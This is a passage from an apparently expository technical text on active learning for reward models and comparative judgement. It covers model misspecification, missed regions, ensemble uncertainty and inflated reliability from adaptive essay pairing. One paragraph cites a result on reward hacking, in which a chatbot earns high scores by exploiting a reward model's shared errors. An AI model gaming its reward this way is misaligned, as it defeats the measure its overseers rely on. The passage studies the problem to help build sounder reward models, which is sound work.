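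If attention is equally low everywhere, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, but uneven attention can reverse it. In Xing's example, answer A is better than B and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. At one setting Xing considers, A beats B in 60% of choices, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three rates, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often the learner queries each pair.

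| Share of queries (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Fitted lead of A over B | Predicted share choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | −0.12 | 47% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | +0.16 | 54% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.41 | 40% |

With equal shares, the reward model ranks B above A. A selection rule that favours near-ties, as in the middle row, happens to correct the order, while one that favours clear winners makes the error worse. So random selection isn't necessarily safer under a misspecified model. Random selection gives the lowest average divergence on the target cases, but the resulting reward model can still rank the best answer second.

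Intransitive choices, such as the earlier cycle among three chatbots, cause the same problem in a more extreme form. Xing found cyclic patterns in human votes from Chatbot Arena that were too large to be sampling noise, so real preference data depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Either uneven attention or pooling voters with different tastes would produce such patterns.

Some errors fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If annotators favor a familiar format by a fixed amount, whatever the alternative, training adds that amount to the score. The query distribution then makes no difference in the long run, and testing the model's fit won't reveal the problem.

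Uncertainty-based selection also tends to pick comparisons with hidden differences, because their predicted outcomes are close to 50-50. Xing shows that answers to these comparisons can carry almost no information about the difference in value. When attention is low, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows as $1/(\beta_z^2\Delta_z^2)$, so halving the attention quadruples the number needed. Changing which questions the learner asks doesn't solve this if annotators still examine the options as superficially as before.

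### A selection rule that allows for a wrong model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, propose a selection rule that takes account of the target distribution. It needs a sample of target cases, but not their labels. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner computes the expected information gain of each candidate query.
2. It measures how far the past queries are from the target sample, using a distance between samples called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It then recalculates this distance with the candidate added and multiplies the information gain by
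$$1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(\text{past queries and candidate},\ \text{target})}{\mathrm{MMD}(\text{past queries},\ \text{target})}.$$
3. It trains a second model on the same answers, with a penalty for agreeing too closely with the main one.
4. It multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that is higher where the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold $\tau$.
5. It asks the query with the highest product and updates the main model by Bayes' rule.

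In the $x^2$ example, the second step stops the learner from repeating the same query. After one query at $x=1$, another at that point would leave the distance unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, the repeated query would score zero, so the learner would have to query a different point.

The extra model in steps 3 and 4 stands in for the best-fitting model in the class, which is unknown. The learner's prediction can differ from the best-fitting model's, which in turn differs from the truth. If these two errors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and Tang and colleagues want queries that encourage this.

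In a test that fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve with ten queries, steps 1 and 2 alone gave a lower error than random selection or plain information gain, and the full rule gave the lowest error. The full rule also did best at locating sound sources and predicting drug concentrations with wrong models. When the models were correct, the differences in final error were small.

It's less clear why the last factor works. For a fitted straight line, the two errors are uncorrelated over the target distribution, so cancellation can't explain the improvement in that test. The factor also depends only on the size of the gap between the two models, and a large gap can just as well mean the errors add together. In the sound and drug tests, the full rule's queries were the least representative of any method compared, so better coverage of the target doesn't explain those results either.

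The rule also requires training a second model, and engineers have to set $\lambda$ and $\tau$ without a reliable method for choosing them. The rule did worse than random selection in the drug test and a harder version of the curve test with $\lambda=0.25$, and at locating sound sources with $\lambda=1$.

### Trusting each answer less

Tang and colleagues' rule changes the questions but keeps the ordinary posterior, which can still be overconfident. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, change the posterior too. They assume that the true process could be any within a set KL divergence of the learner's model, and look for the queries that would be most informative in the worst case. The matching way to update is

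$$p(\theta\mid x,y)\propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

which counts each answer as a fraction $\alpha$ of an answer. They ran 10,000 simulated experiments in which the noise had a different distribution from the one assumed. Ordinary posterior intervals contained the truth much less often than they should have, and lower values of $\alpha$ corrected this. In a simulated A/B test, the best setting also reduced the typical estimation error by about a third, from 0.106 to 0.071.

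Discounting the answers doesn't solve the problem in the $x^2$ example. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ doubles the posterior variance, which delays the false confidence, but the learner still queries only at $x=1$ and still converges to a slope of 1.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) develops a related method and tests it on a preference task. Ten times per run, a simulated shopper rated on a sliding scale which of two baskets of goods was better. In one condition, the researchers corrupted about 40% of the ratings. The table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

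| Selection rule and posterior | Clean ratings | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, ordinary posterior | 0.144 | 0.205 |
| Information gain, discounted posterior | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| Random, discounted posterior | 0.131 | 0.155 |
| Barlas and colleagues' rule, discounted posterior | 0.139 | 0.150 |

Discounting the answers helped when many were corrupted, but the new selection rule did no better than random choice within the margin of error. It also took about 134 minutes per run, compared with 80 for random choice. Barlas and colleagues studied corrupted answers and wrong assumptions about noise, but not wrong assumptions about the shape of the preference function, so their results don't show that the method would prevent the main failure described here.

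They also tested Tang and colleagues' rule on drug concentrations with half the measurements corrupted. Its predictions were closer to the truth on average than those of plain information gain, with a squared-error measure of 1.53 against 1.92, but they were far too confident, with a log loss of 114 against 4.4.

The most direct remedy for a wrong shape is to find the error and change the model. Sloman and colleagues recommend testing for misspecification and setting aside some queries for exploration. In the $x^2$ example, a line with slope 1 predicts an average answer of 0.5 at $x=0.5$, where the true average is 0.25. With 16 answers there, the expected gap is two standard errors, enough to cast doubt on the line. The information-maximising rule would never ask those 16 questions, so an engineer has to add them.

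## Regions the learner never asks about

In the $x^2$ example, the learner never checks the middle of the range because its model class contains only straight lines. A flexible reward model can leave a similar gap, called a missed region, when it is confident and wrong about some group of cases. A rule that favors uncertain cases ranks that group low, so the learner never gets the answers that would correct the model.

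Weighting can correct for a region that the learner asks about too rarely, but not for one that it never asks about, because there are no answers to weight. Suppose emergencies make up 2% of a chatbot's prompts but only 0.2% of the learner's queries. Giving each answer about an emergency a weight of ten restores the right share, although 5,000 queries yield only about ten such answers.

### Twenty random labels

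Learners often begin with a few random queries, because they have no reward model yet to guide the choice. If a kind of prompt makes up a share $\pi$ of use, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss it is $(1-\pi)^n$. For a 2% share, this chance is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, with 20 queries, 13% with 100, and about 1 in 24,000 with 500. Real use includes many small kinds of prompt, and if ten of them have a 2% share each, 20 random queries miss six or seven of the ten on average.

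Missing a group at the start does no lasting harm if the learner queries that group later, and whether it does so depends on how the reward model extrapolates. Suppose that when two answers clearly differ in detail, annotators prefer the more detailed one 90% of the time, except in emergencies, when they prefer the brief one 90% of the time. Every emergency query in the pool compares a brief answer with a detailed one.

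A reward model whose initial training data contained no emergencies has learned to favor detailed answers. It gives the detailed answer a 90% chance of being preferred in emergencies too, and that prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A near-tie has an entropy of about 1 bit, so a rule based on predictive uncertainty picks near-ties first. If 30,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in the pool are near-ties, the learner can request 20,000 labels without asking about any emergencies. It will never ask about them if the labeling budget runs out before the near-ties do.

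The reward model then agrees with annotators on 10% of emergency comparisons when it could have agreed on 90%. Its overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

### Four groups on a line

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which the gap remains no matter how many labels the learner gets. Cases lie on a line in four groups, and each has a positive or negative label. The learner must choose a single threshold, classifying everything to the left as negative and everything to the right as positive. It uses margin-based querying, which selects the unlabelled case closest to the current threshold for labelling.

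The table shows the groups from left to right. Dasgupta and Hsu give the group sizes and total errors, and a third group split in half accounts for those totals.

| Group | Share of cases | True labels | Errors at the learner's threshold | Errors at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
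| 4 | 45% | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

Groups 1 and 4 hold 90% of the cases, so a small random starting sample may well come entirely from them. If it does, the learner puts its threshold between them, inside group 3. It then queries the unlabelled case closest to the threshold, which is also in group 3, as is every later query. The new labels move the threshold to the exact point in group 3 where the labels change, and it stays there with twice the lowest possible error. The learner classifies group 2 as negative with high confidence, so it never queries that group. With 20 random starting labels, the chance of missing group 2 is 36%.

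Dasgupta and Hsu assume an endless supply of cases. In a finite pool, the learner would eventually use up group 3 and have to look elsewhere, but in a pool of 100,000 that takes about 5,000 labels. They also expect the problem to be worse with many features, since there are more places where a group like this could be missed.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a learner that avoids this problem. Cases arrive one at a time in their natural proportions, and the learner keeps every threshold whose error on the labels so far is close to the lowest. If the remaining thresholds disagree about a case, the learner asks for its label. Otherwise it fills in the label they agree on. After a few answers from groups 1 and 4, the learner still keeps every threshold between those groups. These thresholds disagree about group 2, so the learner asks for a label when a case from that group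 arrives.

The learner must tolerate some errors because even the best threshold gets half of group 3 wrong. If it dropped a threshold after one contrary label, it would discard the best one as soon as it received a negative label in group 3.

This learner can check for disagreement by fitting its data twice, once with each possible label for the new case, and testing whether both fits are good enough. With a large reward model, this would take two training runs for every candidate query.

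### Missed clusters and hierarchical sampling

Researchers in text classification call this problem the missed cluster effect. *DEUCE* (2025) says it occurs when a selection strategy neglects whole classes, or clusters within a class, and credits Schütze and colleagues with first recognising it in 2006. Schütze's group suggested making more use of subject knowledge. In 2011 Dligach and Palmer proposed a remedy for programs that identify which sense of a word a writer meant. Their method measures uncertainty with a language model's probabilities, which don't depend on the task's labels.

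Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to make the learner's doubt about a region depend on how many answers it has from there:

1. Software sorts the unlabelled cases into a tree of clusters, with everything in one cluster at the top and similar cases together further down.
2. The learner asks about random cases from the top cluster and records the answers for every smaller cluster they belong to.
3. When the answers show that splitting a cluster gives purer parts, the learner splits it.
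4. It picks the next cluster with probability proportional to its size times an upper bound on its error, meaning the largest share of cases that could plausibly differ from the cluster's assigned label. It then asks about a random case from that cluster.
5. When the budget runs out, every case gets the majority label of its cluster.

A cluster with no labels has an upper bound of 100%, regardless of what a model would extrapolate. Suppose the tree has separated emergencies from other prompts, and the label records whether annotators preferred the more detailed answer. If at most 25% of the other comparisons go to the briefer answer, multiplying each cluster's share of use by its upper bound gives selection weights of $0.02\times1=0.02$ for emergencies and $0.98\times0.25=0.245$ for the rest. Emergencies then get 7.5% of the next queries, nearly four times their share of use. If the tree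 hasn't separated them yet, they still get their usual share of the random draws within the larger cluster.

The bound shrinks as consistent answers accumulate but never reaches zero, so the learner keeps checking clusters that look pure. Dasgupta and Hsu call this "cautionary exploration". They tested the method on 43,500 records in seven classes, the rarest with about six members. The method needed 880 queries to find an example of every class, while random sampling needed over 8,000.

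The method can also do worse than random sampling. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size, one with 5% of its cases in the minority and the other split evenly. The learner samples the evenly split cluster ten times as often. If no further split can make that cluster purer, most of those labels are wasted, while the other cluster might have been divisible into pure ones. Preference data have many clusters that stay mixed however they are split, because annotators really do disagree on near-ties. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the damage is limited, since the learner can neglect the improvable clusters only when its error is already within about twice that of a good partition.

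The clusters also have to match the labels to some degree. Dasgupta and Hsu got poor clusters when they grouped newsgroup posts by raw word counts, so they had to try other representations of the text.

Their experiments also show that margin-based querying often works well. It beat random sampling on handwritten digits and on all four pairs of newsgroups, and on the digits it overtook hierarchical sampling after about 2,000 labels. This is good evidence that missed regions weren't the main source of average error on those tasks. It is weaker evidence about small groups, which barely affect an average.

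### Why an ensemble can agree without evidence

A Bayesian learner will query a region if it is uncertain whether its estimates extrapolate there. Suppose its model allows preferences in emergencies either to match those elsewhere or to be reversed. If it assigns reversal a 30% probability, a query about an emergency has an expected information gain of 0.46 bits, while a comparison already known to be a near-tie has none. At 1%, the gain falls to 0.025 bits, and many other queries may offer more.

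Exact posteriors are out of reach for large reward models, so engineers often use ensemble disagreement instead. Write the score that member $k$ gives to an answer $x$ as

$$r_k(x)=r^*(x)+b(x)+d_k(x),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error that all members share, and $d_k$ is the member's own deviation, which averages to zero over the ensemble. The disagreement is the variance of $d_k$. The shared error $b$ doesn't affect it, however large $b$ is, and adding more members of the same kind doesn't help.

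Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a related result about reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Training a chatbot on a larger ensemble of reward models brings it closer to one trained on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

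Ensemble members usually have a lot in common. They learn from the same answers, and engineers often attach them to one frozen language model, as Melo and colleagues did with small adapter networks. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on a frozen Gemma-2B model, each with 2,048 trainable parameters.

For heads that simply weight the language model's features, the mathematics shows when they can disagree. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights of head $k$ and $X$ the difference in features between two answers, so that the head predicts a lead of $\theta_k\cdot X$. Without a penalty on the weights, each training step moves $\theta_k$ only along the feature differences in the training comparisons. Split a new comparison into $X=X_\parallel+X_\perp$, where $X_\parallel$ is the part that combinations of training comparisons can reproduce and $X_\perp$ is at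 right angles to all of them. If training brings every head to the same best fit, two heads $j$ and $k$ differ on the new comparison by

$$(\theta_k^{0}-\theta_j^{0})\cdot X_\perp,$$

where $\theta^0$ are their random starting weights.

The heads therefore disagree only if the new comparison has features that the training comparisons lacked. If the language model's features record how detailed an answer is, but not whether detail suits the situation, then $X_\perp$ is zero for comparisons about emergencies, and all the heads predict with high confidence that the detailed answer is better.

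A penalty that pulls weights towards zero would also shrink the useful disagreement between ensemble members along $X_\perp$. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead penalises each member for moving away from its own random initial weights, which keeps the members diverse.

Using different underlying language models helps only partly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each for every task. On familiar data, all 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy. On chatbot outputs that had shifted away from that data, they disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore reveal some unfamiliar cases.

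An ensemble of reward models can miss errors that all its members share. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. A chatbot trained with an ensemble of differently pretrained reward models produced lists about half the time, because the members all overrated them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

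Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors on one frozen image encoder to forecast how a block moves when a robot pushes it. On a slippery floor, the predictors' error rose to 2.79 times and their disagreement fell to 0.77 times their usual levels. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors had not learned to use the block's response to earlier pushes, which would have shown that the floor was slippery. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more diverse ensemble to fix this.

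### Measurements on unfamiliar prompts

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general preference data. They measured how much scores varied between the models on ordinary chat and on five specialised datasets covering mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. The ensemble's average uncertainty was about the same on all six datasets. They also proposed a single reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and it was more uncertain on the unfamiliar, specialised data.

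This supports the worry about shared errors, but Sun and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own. The ensemble's similar uncertainty across the six datasets would also be reasonable if it were equally accurate on all of them, which comparing average uncertainties can't rule out.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty on RewardBench, a standard test set. No method was best in every case, and the choice of starting model had a large effect. Methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better if that model had already been trained to judge answers. In detailed checks on two model sizes, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average.

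That figure can occur even when the learner has missed a region. In the emergency example, the reward model's predictions are off by 0.8 on 2% of comparisons, which adds at most 0.016 to the average difference. Good calibration over a whole test set therefore doesn't show that uncertainty is reliable in every part of it.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no significant gain from using an ensemble to choose queries on human preference data. On synthetic data, where the true noise was known, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its error, possibly because all its members started from the same pretrained model.

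Some methods select unfamiliar prompts without relying on the reward model's uncertainty. Melo and colleagues add a score for prompts that differ from those already chosen, and *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) pairs targeted queries with random ones.

### Stopping when uncertainty is low

Engineers also need to decide when to stop collecting labels. A natural rule, stopping when no remaining query has much uncertainty or expected information gain, relies on the same estimates that caused the learner to miss the region.

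In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, each query near the threshold roughly halves the part of group 3 where the labels could change. After ten such queries, only about $5\%/2^{10}=0.005\%$ of all cases are still in doubt, so almost any stopping rule of this kind would end the querying, even though the true error is still 5%. A stricter rule would only add more labels in group 3.

If the learner stops when the reward model accurately predicts the answers to its latest questions, it can still miss a region, because the selection rule chose those questions too. Stopping at a fixed budget doesn't find the missed region either, but it at least doesn't suggest that the learner has finished.

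A random sample of new comparisons gives independent evidence, but overall accuracy on that sample may not reveal errors on emergencies. Suppose the engineer labels 500 comparisons, about 10 of them emergencies, and the reward model is 90% confident in every prediction. If that confidence is accurate, the model will be wrong about 50 times. If it gets most emergencies wrong, it will be wrong about 58 times, which could easily be chance. But it will be wrong on about 9 of the 10 emergencies instead of 1, which is far too many to be chance. The engineer will see this only by checking emergencies separately, and the reward model's own uncertainty gives no reason to do so.

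## Inflated reliability in adaptive comparison of essays

The best-documented case of false confidence from actively selected comparisons comes from school examinations. In comparative judgement, examiners look at two essays at a time and say which is better, instead of marking each one. Software then fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices to give each essay a score. The model uses only the record of which essays beat which, not their content.

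*The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, by Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, cites a finding that a reliability of 0.90 takes about 37 comparisons per essay when the pairs are roughly random. For 150 essays that is 2,775 comparisons, since each comparison involves two essays. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, by Benton and Gallacher, reports 3.5 minutes per comparison. At that rate, the examiners would need about 160 hours.

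Adaptive comparative judgement, which Alastair Pollitt helped to develop, saves comparisons by pairing work of similar quality. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes how it worked in an early trial on 357 design portfolios:

1. The software paired the portfolios at random for the first round.
2. For the next three rounds it paired portfolios that had the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
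3. From then on it re-estimated every score after each round and paired portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 apart, so that the better one should win two times out of three.

A pair that far apart gives about 90% as much information as an even match. The judges compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs, and the software reported a reliability of 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

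### Scale separation reliability

That figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), an estimate of how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. If $S^2$ is the variance of the $K$ estimated scores and $\mathrm{se}_i$ is the standard error of score $i$, then

$$\mathrm{SSR}=\frac{S^2-\mathrm{MSE}}{S^2},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \mathrm{se}_i^2,\qquad \mathrm{se}_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}.$$

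The sum in the last formula runs over the comparisons that item $i$ took part in, and $p_{ij}$ is its predicted chance of winning each one. The portfolio scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of $(9-0.45)/9=0.95$.

SSR works reasonably well when the software doesn't look for close matches. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) split each of 26 groups of judges in half and found that SSR was a good guide to how well the two halves' scores agreed. But the formula doesn't account for how the pairs were chosen. If the pairing rule spreads the scores apart, $S^2$ and the reported reliability both rise without any new information about the essays.

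### From random answers to real essays

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can push scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 even when the data are random. The true reliability in that case is zero, because every difference between the scores is due to chance.

Pollitt objected that the simulations didn't represent real data, so the critics collected some. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, used English essays by 16-year-olds. Eighteen examiners judged 150 essays in adaptive pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and the SSR was 0.97. To see how far the pairing had stretched the scale, almost the same examiners compared 20 of the essays all against all, which put the figure at 0.82. Another 16 examiners judged the 150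 essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons each, and the SSR was 0.70. (Later analysis moved the last two figures slightly, to 0.84 and 0.72.)

The adaptive scores were no better than the scores from random pairs at predicting outside marks. The random-pair scores correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Benton and Gallacher also compared both sets of scores with the students' other results. The correlation with English coursework was 0.51 for adaptive pairing and 0.57 for random pairing, and the correlation with English literature was 0.58 for adaptive and 0.61 for random.

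With about 125 students, gaps that small could be due to chance, but they are hard to reconcile with a reliability of 0.97. Because of measurement error, an observed correlation is roughly proportional to the square root of the reliability. If the random scores had a reliability of 0.72 and the adaptive ones 0.97, the coursework correlation should have risen from 0.57 to about 0.66, but it fell.

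The software's developers ran into the same problem. According to Kimbell, they had two teams judge the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64. Two earlier studies of mathematics work found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with an SSR of around 0.9, so the size of the inflation varies.

### How early luck turns into a gap

Suppose eight essays are exactly equal in quality, so every comparison is a coin toss. The first round produces four winners and four losers. The software then ranks the winners higher, and pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. Only two of the next 36 comparisons are between a first-round winner and a first-round loser, and each group wins one of them. Random pairing would produce about 20 such comparisons.

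| | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| First round, winners against losers | 4–0 | 4–0 |
| Later comparisons between the groups | 1–1 | 10–10 |
| Total | 5–1 | 14–10 |
| Estimated gap between the groups | $\ln(5/1)=1.61$ | $\ln(14/10)=0.34$ |

The true gap between the groups is zero, and the estimates treat all essays within a group as equal. Both methods start with the same lucky round, but random pairing then collects evidence that mostly cancels its effect. The adaptive rule makes 34 of its 36 later comparisons within groups, which provide no evidence about whether the groups are equal.

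The same thing then happens within each group, and the errors accumulate. An essay that wins 7 of 10 comparisons against opponents with a score of 0 gets a score of $\ln(7/3)=0.85$. If its opponents have scores of 1 because they were lucky earlier, the same record gives it 1.85. Pairing essays with similar scores also keeps the calculated standard errors small. Verhavert and colleagues repeat Bramley and Vitello's phrase that the method "capitalizes on chance". The effect resembles the winner's curse that Hauser and Toubia found in conjoint surveys.

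In the study of 150 essays, the adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.77 for the random pairs. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) pooled all the comparisons in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* and got a standard deviation of 1.52. The adaptive scores' SSR of 0.97 implies a typical standard error of about 0.8. With that standard error and a standard deviation of 1.52, the SSR would be only 0.72. This calculation is rough, because the standard errors would also change if the scores moved closer together, but it shows that most of the reported precision came from the exaggerated spread of the scores.

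The pairing rule drops out of the likelihood here too, so Hamilton and Tawn instead attribute the bias to adaptive pairing making records with extreme scores more common. The bias affects point estimates, whereas an exact posterior with the right prior for essay quality would account for the luck in those scores.

### Four penalties and a bootstrap

An essay that wins all its comparisons has an infinite score under plain maximum likelihood, so analysts usually add a penalty that pulls scores towards the middle. Hamilton and Tawn tested whether the penalty also controls the stretching. They simulated 100 items over 20 rounds, which makes 1,000 comparisons, and gave the true scores a standard deviation of 2. They ran 1,000 assessments for each of three distributions of quality, with random pairing and with Swiss pairing, and compared four penalties:

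- The $\epsilon$-adjustment, the most common one in this field, depends on an item's win rate. At the default setting, 20 wins out of 20 count as 19.7.
- The dummy-item penalty gives every item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average item.
- Firth's penalty uses the information in the comparisons to remove the largest part of the bias, but the usual version assumes that the pairs don't depend on earlier results.
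- The $\alpha$-adjustment gives every item a tiny fraction of a win and a loss against every other item, adding up to 0.3 of each.

All four methods worked well with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, every method still overestimated strong items and underestimated weak ones, and only the $\alpha$-adjustment kept the overall standard deviation close to 2.

The $\epsilon$-adjustment fails because Swiss pairing keeps win rates near 50%. A very strong essay paired with other strong essays might win only 12 of 20 comparisons, so the penalty is only $0.3\times(2\times0.6-1)=0.06$ of a win. The $\alpha$-adjustment uses the essay's predicted win rate against the whole field. If that rate is 95%, the penalty is $0.3\times(2\times0.95-1)=0.27$ of a win, more than four times as much.

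The real essays showed a similar pattern. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated scores.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite value | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| $\epsilon=0.3$ | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

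The choice of penalty has little effect when all the data are used, but it changes the spread by a factor of three when only adaptive pairs are used. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ works for the adaptive pairs but shrinks the spread too much for random pairs, so no single value suits every pairing rule.

Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by replaying the whole assessment on a computer:

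1. Estimate the scores $\hat\lambda_i$ from the real comparisons.
2. Treat these scores as the truth and simulate a new assessment. Keep the real first-round pairs, but let the pairing rule choose every later pair from the simulated results.
3. Estimate the scores again from the simulated comparisons.
4. Repeat this $m$ times (they used 40) and subtract the average shift:

$$\hat\lambda_i^{\text{corrected}}=\hat\lambda_i-\Big(\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^m\hat\lambda_i^{(s)}-\hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

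If an essay has an estimated score of 3.0 and simulations starting from that value give 3.6 on average, the procedure estimates the bias as 0.6 and corrects the score to 2.4. In tests with Swiss pairing, this brought the bias close to zero regardless of the initial penalty. With random pairing, there was little bias left to correct.

To use the bootstrap, the analyst needs to know the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't try it on the 150 real essays because the details of the rule weren't available. The simulated judges follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the bootstrap won't remove errors that arise when real judges depart from it.

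### Is adaptive pairing still worth it?

The method's defenders accepted the criticism and changed the software. Kimbell reports simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who found that inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing items whose scores are at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart, instead of 0.67, and not trusting the SSR until round 15 with a gap of 1.5 or round 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. RM, which now owns the software, has adopted the changes. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* describes a shift towards reading SSR in context instead of treating it alone as proof of quality.

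Bramley also asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more work. That depends on how widely the items' true scores are spread. If their standard deviation is 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair gives on average about half the information of an even match. A pair 1.5 apart gives 60% and a pair 2.5 apart only 28%, so the safer settings have little or no advantage over random pairing. If the standard deviation is 6.6, the value Rangel-Smith and Lynch used for expert judges, a random pair gives about 17%, and adaptive pairing is far more efficient. In their simulations of highly discriminating judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability up to ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

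A spread that wide needs evidence from non-adaptive comparisons, because adaptive pairing itself widens the estimated spread. The pooled data from experienced English examiners gave a spread of 1.52.

The results from real essays give some support to adaptive pairing, since even the reduced reliability of 0.82 is higher than the 0.70 from random pairs with nearly as many comparisons. But different examiners judged the two sets, and the adaptive scores didn't match the outside marks any better. Hamilton and Tawn think the efficiency gain is real but that poor estimation methods are limiting it. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of concerns about inflated reliability.

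Verhavert and colleagues tested a way to keep close pairing without the feedback. Computerised exams choose questions to suit each student, but their designers fix the difficulty of every question beforehand by testing it on hundreds of other students. For essays, the equivalent is a set of reference essays with fixed scores. The software compares each new essay only with reference essays near its current estimate, so a lucky new essay can't raise its opponents' scores. In a simulation with 20 comparisons per new essay, average reliability was 0.93, against 0.77 with roughly random pairs, and the estimated scores had the same spread as the true scores.

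Building the reference set took about 30 comparisons per essay in their trial with real examiners. Using too few comparisons stretches the scores again. With a reference set based on only eight comparisons per essay, the new essays' scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.4, compared with 2.15 in the full assessment. They recommend a reference set with a reliability of at least 0.80.

### Essays and reward models

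Part of this problem arises only when each item has its own score. An essay score rests on perhaps 14 comparisons, so one lucky win matters. A reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so comparisons of answers to similar prompts can correct a lucky result. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the chatbot writes new answers for each batch of prompts, so the same answer doesn't climb round after round. Chatbot leaderboards are closer to the essay case because each chatbot has its own score, although established chatbots have far more votes than an essay has comparisons.

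A similar problem could still arise with the features a reward model learns. If the first few annotators happen to prefer long answers, the learner may treat the effect of length as settled and select pairs of equal length, which can't reveal the mistake. None of the essay studies trained a reward model, so we can't tell from them how large this effect would be.

Exaggerated score differences would matter more in RLHF than in a ranking. Verhavert and colleagues note that adaptive pairing may do little harm when only the order of the students matters. RLHF uses the size of the score differences and weighs them against a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving that penalty, so a reward model that exaggerates differences makes training push the chatbot more strongly toward high-scoring responses.

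Disagreement between judges can also inflate SSR, even when pairs are chosen at random. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma compare SSR with the true reliability, which is the squared correlation between true and estimated scores and is known only in simulations. They list judges with inconsistent standards as another situation in which SSR can exceed the true reliability. Preference annotators often disagree too.

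The check that exposed the problem in the International Baccalaureate essays also works for reward models. Engineers can run the whole process twice, with separate annotators and separately chosen queries, and compare the two reward models' scores on a random sample of target cases. An ensemble trained on one set of answers cannot replace this check, because the same chance results in the early answers affect all its members.

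## Feedback loops when the trained model supplies the next questions

A chatbot's answers change as it is trained. If engineers collect preferences in several rounds, annotators in later rounds compare answers from a chatbot trained partly on earlier labels. An early error in the reward model can therefore change which comparisons are available later, including the ones that would have corrected it.

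### The policy loop and the selection loop

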